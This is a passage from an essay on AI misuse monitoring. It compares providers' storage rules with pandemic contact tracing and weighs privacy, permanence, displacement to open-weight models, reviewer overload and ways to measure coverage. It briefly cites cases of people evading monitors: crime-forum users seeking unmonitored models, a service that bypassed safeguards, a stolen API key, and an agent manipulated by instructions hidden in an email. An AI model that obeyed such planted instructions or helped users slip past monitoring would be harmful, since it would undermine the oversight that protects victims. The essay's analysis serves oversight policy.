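People who didn't use contact-tracing apps were seldom trying to avoid detection. Most had an unsuitable phone, distrusted the government or never got round to installing the app. A few probably wanted to avoid quarantine, but hardly anyone avoided the apps to infect other people. The apps did miss some groups with high infection rates, so their gaps weren't random. Still, missing people who are at risk is very different from missing people who are trying to avoid detection.

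Some evidence suggests that criminals look for unmonitored models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that users of crime forums, at all skill levels, were exploring models they could run themselves, partly to avoid moderation and account bans. But Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* calls this self-hosting "aspirational but limited" and describes most of these people as struggling with poor output. Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed, so some customers who thought they had left the monitored systems were still using them.

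The left-hand column of odds may be closer to the truth for zero data retention (ZDR), because providers decide which businesses can have it. A bank is much less likely than an anonymous account to be run by criminals. Stolen credentials weaken this protection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole a company's API key, which lets software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such thieves may not know or care whether the stolen account is monitored.

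All but one of the misuse cases in that report involved Claude models outside the June storage rule. The exception was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output without permission. Anthropic attributes the near absence of misuse on its newest models to their stronger safeguards. Attackers may also have avoided models with compulsory storage, or those models may have been too new to have been misused much, since the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and the first of them came out in June.

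Counts of detected misuse can't establish whether misusers strongly prefer unmonitored access. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, but nobody knows how many others it missed. If misusers do have that preference, exceptions to a storage rule are dangerous unless the provider vets the customers who receive them. This danger is a much better argument for mandatory monitoring than the p² rule, provided the people a provider most wants to watch don't leave.

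### Companies' secrets and users' conversations

The court rulings against tracing programmes are a poor argument against incident reporting as such. A mandatory contact-tracing app made people give up some privacy in their own lives, while mandatory incident reporting makes a company give up commercial secrecy about a product it chose to sell. The incident may also have harmed people who never agreed to the risk. The company's objections still matter, especially if a report would expose a security flaw, but they are weaker than a person's objection to the state recording whom they meet.

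The contact-tracing findings are more relevant to logs, which contain other people's conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of how much information an investigation may need. In one test of Microsoft's Copilot agent, researchers hid instructions in an email and got the agent to reveal sensitive data. To explain how this happened, an investigator would want the email, the user's request, the agent's written reasoning and a record of the tools it used. Together, these records could reveal a lot about the user and the sender of the email, neither of whom is the company with the duty to report.

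Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep and give investigators on request. A legislature could therefore require prompt reports with little personal information and set stricter conditions for access to the company's logs. Removing names would not be enough to protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

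A duty to report can be quite broad without intruding on people the way a compulsory contact-tracing app does. But a duty to store every conversation would intrude in that way, even if the law applied only to companies, because much of the burden would fall on users, who may not know which company has their conversations.

### Emergency powers and permanent monitoring

Governments could promise to end contact tracing when the pandemic ended. Some were slow to end it, but judges could compare infections and vaccinations with their levels when the programme began. AI monitoring has no obvious end date. Anthropic placed six models under its storage policy in three rounds between June and November 2026. The policy allows for changes to the list but contains no test for removing a model. The 30-day limit applies to each conversation, so Anthropic can keep storing new ones indefinitely.

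The expected permanence of AI monitoring makes compulsory storage harder to justify by analogy with a pandemic, because people may accept an intrusion for a year that they would refuse for life. Health authorities had to build their apps within weeks, and several governments acted before they had a proper law. A legislature that expects AI monitoring to last doesn't have that excuse, because it has time to write the safeguards into a statute and have outsiders test the system.

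A condition for ending the monitoring could partly replace an expiry date. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from disease surveillance and proposes six phases for each type of incident, ranging from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. The appropriate measures would depend on the phase. For example, a law could end compulsory storage once serious misuse had stayed below a set number of cases per million sessions for a year.

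That condition would be hard to apply. A low rate might mean that the danger had passed, or that the monitoring was deterring people. The rate might also never fall. The same paper estimates that the risk from deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of its data. Its estimate for autonomous vehicles surged after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 but subsided within six to twelve months.

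### Leaving for a model nobody watches

AI customers can change providers, whereas a Chinese resident who disliked the health code couldn't sign up with a different health authority. A law that covered every provider in a country would stop customers from choosing the one that monitors least. Such a law would have much less effect on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that people can host such models privately, with no data going back to the developer, and that the developer can't shut them down.

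How much people lose by switching depends on how far these models trail the best commercial ones:

| Measure | Gap | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, best open-weight model (December 2026) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, best American open-weight model (December 2026) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cyber capability, best open-weight model (October 2026) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
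| Cyber capability, two leading open-weight models (mid-2026) | 4–7 months | AISI |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by the date a public commercial model first reached the same score, and notes that companies may have reached it earlier with private models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), use different tests, so the two cyber estimates don't show that the gap has widened since the summer. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

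A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Developing the attacks cost about $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

Compulsory monitoring is less useful when misusers can leave for open-weight models, but it still has some benefit. In the earlier example, 444 of 1,000 misusers are monitored and 556 are not. If a new rule ends unmonitored access and half of the 556 move to open-weight models, the provider can see 722 of the 1,000. The other 278 are still unobserved, but they have to work with older capabilities. If all 556 leave, the provider sees no more misusers than before, and the rule's only benefit is that those 556 go without the newest models for some months.

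That delay suggests when the storage rule could end for each model. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released on November 4, scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which came out 148 days earlier. From then on, a misuser could get similar general capability without any provider watching, yet Fable 5 was still under Anthropic's storage policy later that month. If the cyber gap stays at six or seven months, open-weight models should reach Fable 5's level at hacking in December 2026 or January 2027. Storage would still catch misusers who find a hosted model easier to use, since the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. But the case for storing everyone's conversations gets weaker as open-weight models improve, and a regulator could reasonably require a provider to justify the rule again once they match the hosted model.

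Some open-weight use could still leave a record. Many people run these models on rented servers, and the hosting company could keep logs or investigate complaints. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover this whole supply chain. The hosting company would face the same privacy objections as an AI provider, and a determined attacker could avoid this oversight by buying their own hardware.

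### From an alert to a decision

Each person who received a contact-tracing alert had to decide whether to stay at home. A false alarm could keep that person at home for several days, but the app could send a million warnings without officials having to handle each one. An AI alert usually goes to a reviewer, who must understand what happened and have the authority to suspend the account or stop the agent.

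False alarms therefore accumulate with the provider's reviewers. Suppose a provider checks 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them involve serious misuse. Its classifiers catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other sessions. The reviewers receive about 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are genuine, whereas about 6% of the people warned by the app in England and Wales were infected. At ten minutes per alert, the provider would need about 210 people working eight hours a day. If it could review only 2,000 alerts and chose them at random, it would find about 18 of the 90 genuine cases.

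In this example, making more customers accept storage would achieve almost nothing, because the reviewers are already overloaded. The provider would do better to rank the alerts or hire more reviewers. Extra coverage helps when reviewers have spare capacity, or when linking sessions makes the alerts more accurate, which is one of the main reasons for storing sessions.

Reviewers may also have very little time. In one attack that Anthropic describes, the intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened the alert the next morning would be too late to prevent that, but could still stop attacks on other victims.

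A reviewer with authority can achieve more than any single recipient of a tracing alert. Closing one account can end an operation against dozens of organisations, without thousands of people having to give up a week's wages. Where nobody has that authority, detection is much less useful. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* contrasts Uber, which stopped its self-driving tests immediately after a fatal crash in 2018, with deepfake tools that anonymous users had already copied thousands of times. The paper's measure of deepfake risk fell markedly after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but not after later international declarations and laws. The estimate is rough because it relies on media reports, but it fits the idea that monitoring works best where someone can act on the result.

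### How researchers could measure coverage

Nobody has yet measured the share of AI misuse that monitoring detects. Records of autonomous vehicle collisions show what better data would add. In California, companies that test these vehicles on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12).

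The comparison shows that public databases are a poor guide even to the trend, but it doesn't give a simple coverage rate, because the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would mention. The number of incidents in the database was flat while the vehicles drove more, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. For AI models, the equivalent of mileage would be counts of sessions or agent tasks, divided into those the provider stored, those it only screened in real time and those it did not check. Providers could publish these totals without revealing any conversation.

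Providers could measure how much their checks miss by planting test attacks in their own traffic, much as Spanish researchers planted simulated infections on La Gomera. Outside testers would run some attacks in a single session and spread others over several accounts, without telling the monitoring staff. This would replace the assumed detection rates above with measured ones, but it would not show how many real attackers avoid the system.

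Epidemiologists estimate the number of unrecorded cases by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a provider's monitors find 60 incidents in a month, outsiders report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If they caught 30% of all incidents, there were about 200. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, it will underestimate the total and overstate the share that the monitors caught.

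Researchers could use Anthropic's move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to study selection. Customers that used Fable under temporary ZDR will start to have their traffic checked over time. If these customers shared their number of confirmed alerts, researchers could compare their rate of misuse with the rate among customers whose traffic Anthropic stored all along. The alerts go to the customers, so the study would need their cooperation, and those with embarrassing results might decline. Even a partial answer would help show which column of the selection table applies to vetted businesses.

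Evidence about the misuse of open-weight models needs to come from the victims' side. Ezell and colleagues point out that current incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning, because contributions are voluntary. Security firms that investigate break-ins sometimes recover the attacker's tools, and they could record in a standard form whether the model ran through a commercial provider or on a machine the attacker controlled. A few hundred such cases would give a first estimate of how much misuse no provider can monitor.
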